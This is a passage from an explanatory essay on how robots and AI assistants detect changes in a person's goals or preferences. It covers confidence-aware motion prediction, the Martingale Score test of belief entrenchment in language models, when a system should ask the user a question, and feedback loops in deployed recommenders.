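A robot can also track how well its model explains what a person is doing. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) use β, the parameter for how reliably a person picks the efficient move, as a measure of confidence in the robot's model. The robot updates its estimate of β after each movement it observes. When the estimate is low, the robot predicts that the person could go almost anywhere and gives her more room.

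Suppose a robot is 95% confident in a model in which a walker takes the most direct of four directions 90% of the time. The alternative is that she picks a direction at random. A step in one of the other three directions has a probability of 0.033 under the model and 0.25 under the alternative. The robot's confidence falls to 72% after one such step, 25% after two, and 4% after three.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone, which either updated β or kept it fixed at a high or low value. In one setting, the walkers avoided a coffee spill that wasn't in the drone's model. Updating β kept the drone further from the walkers and got it to its destination sooner than either fixed value. In another, the walkers visited two destinations on the drone's list and then headed for one that wasn't on it. The drone kept a similar distance from the walkers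 either way, but arrived several seconds sooner when it updated β.

Confidence fell in both settings, though only the second involved an unmodelled goal. A distracted walker who took a wrong turn would also lower confidence. Further observation can help tell these causes apart, because someone with a new destination keeps moving towards it, while someone avoiding a spill returns to her path. Meanwhile, a robot can keep its distance whatever the cause. An assistant has no equally simple response, because a mistaken click and a new preference call for different replies.

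Newer work makes this kind of inference much faster. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) estimates the person's goal and β together, updates predictions 125 times a second, and demonstrates the method on a real robot moving among several people. Estimating both helps distinguish a switch between listed goals from a goal the list lacks. If the person switches to another listed goal, that goal gains probability and β can stay high. If β falls for every listed goal, the list may be missing one. The demonstration concerned safe navigation, so it is only indirect evidence about detecting changed goals.

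### The Martingale Score

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that doesn't require correct answers for whether a model gives too much weight to its initial opinion. The test relies on the fact that a Bayesian reasoner's current belief equals the average belief she expects to hold after seeing new evidence. If she could predict that she would become more confident, she should be more confident already.

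In the mug example, suppose a model gives the mug a probability of 0.8, and the person steps towards their goal 80% of the time. The next step will be towards the mug with probability 0.68, which raises the model's belief to 0.94. Otherwise the step is towards the book, which lowers the belief to 0.5. The average belief after the step, 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5, is again 0.8.

The test collects a model's beliefs on many questions before and after it reasons about them, then fits the regression

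b_after − b_before = M × b_before + c + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero. A positive score means that the model's updates tend to reinforce its prior beliefs. With a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 rises by 0.05 more on average than one that starts at 0.3.

He and colleagues tested six language models with three kinds of instructions on forecasting questions, debates about values and decisions to accept or reject scientific papers. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, rated the confidence expressed at each stage from 0 to 1. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instructions and task. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for debates. Instructions to think critically hardly changed the overall average, which was 0.072 with them and 0.075 with no instructions.

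Random errors in rating the initial belief can't explain the positive scores, because such errors would lower the slope. On forecasting questions, predictions were less accurate when scores were further from zero. At a score of about 0.04, the models did worse than someone who always answers 50%. He and colleagues found no such link for paper acceptance decisions, possibly because those decisions are themselves noisy. They studied how models reason, not how they respond to new outside evidence, so the results don't show that the same models keep relying on outdated views of a user.

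The test needs care when applied to human intent, because even a correct belief about a goal can move predictably if the goal may change. With a hazard rate H, allowing for a switch moves the probability p that the goal is the mug to p(1 − H) + (1 − p)H. The expected change is therefore H − 2Hp, which has a slope of −2H. At H = 0.05, an ideal model would score −0.1. A model biased toward its existing beliefs by enough to add 0.1 would score zero and wrongly appear perfectly rational.

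A developer can ask the model about something that stays fixed, such as what the user wanted on 1 June. Later evidence may change the model's belief about that date, but the direction of the change should not be predictable from the earlier belief. The developer could log these beliefs for many users and score how predictable the changes are, without knowing what any of the users wanted. A score near zero would not prove that the model had detected later changes in preferences, because a model can be right about 1 June and still not account for how the user's preferences have changed since.

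### Asking the person

Asking the user can reveal in one turn what a detector needs days to infer. *CAPTURE* gives a condition for when to ask. Let κ be the penalty for asking, measured in the same units as errors, and ε the chance that the answer is misleading. If κ + ε is less than the lowest error rate achievable without asking, asking beats every rule that never asks. For example, if asking is as bad as a 5% chance of error and 3% of answers mislead, the system should ask when its best guess without asking would be wrong more than 8% of the time.

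The condition compares asking with deciding now, but the system could also wait for more evidence. In the earlier example, two rejections in a row bring S to 1.5. If the user's preferences have changed, the detector needs about five more days on average to reach its threshold of 3. She would reject 60% of suggestions instead of 20% during that time, so waiting would mean about two extra bad suggestions. If a question annoys her half as much as a bad suggestion, asking is better than waiting once the probability of a change exceeds about 25%. If her next few choices would show whether her preferences have changed anyway, waiting is better.

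CAPTURE's system asks the user a question when it is uncertain enough about how to handle a new claim about them, and its designers tuned it to ask at most once in 12 interactions. An overconfident system would rarely ask, so a rise in rejections should also be able to prompt a question. Language models may need explicit instructions to ask. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), they did not tend to ask questions unprompted in planning tasks where a robot knew only some of a person's goals.

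A robot can sometimes learn about a person's goal without asking. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, the robot acts so that the person's next move will reveal more about her goal. The method assumes that the goal stays the same during the interaction, and the paper leaves changing goals to future work.

### Feedback loops and evidence from deployed systems

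Users can choose only from the options a system offers, and an outdated model selects those options. Suppose a café app learned that a customer likes coffee and now shows her nothing else. If she now prefers tea but still wants a hot drink, she may keep ordering coffee. The app then logs each order as an accepted suggestion, which lowers a detector's score and strengthens the old prior. Fitting a model to her recent choices doesn't help, because they are all coffee. This problem is separate from a system changing what people want, because here the customer's preference has changed but the log doesn't show it.

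The overall acceptance rate also becomes misleading when users whom the model serves badly quit, because their departure raises it. If 1,000 users accept 80% of suggestions, and then 100 of them change and accept only 40%, the overall rate drops to 76%. If half of the changed users then quit, it rises to 77.9%, and if all of them quit, it returns to 80%.

*Stay or Stray* (2026) reports that the rate at which users left a commercial music recommender correlated highly with how well the service matched their preferences. The correlation doesn't show whether those users' preferences had changed or the service had never suited them.

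There is little other published evidence from deployed systems. The detector benchmarks use simulated streams or standard datasets, and the closest test of a personal assistant, CAPTURE's study of 40 people, lasted two to three weeks. None of this work establishes how long a widely used assistant takes to detect that a user's preferences have changed.

Operators could collect better evidence by replacing a small, random share of the model's suggestions with ones it would not choose. If the café app occasionally suggested tea, a rise in tea orders would reveal a change that could not be seen in the coffee-only log. The share has to be small because most of these replacements will be worse than the model's own suggestions. If the app made one suggestion a day and replaced 5% of them, each user would see a replacement about every 20 days. That is often enough to detect a change across thousands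 of users within weeks, but far too infrequent to detect one in a single person.
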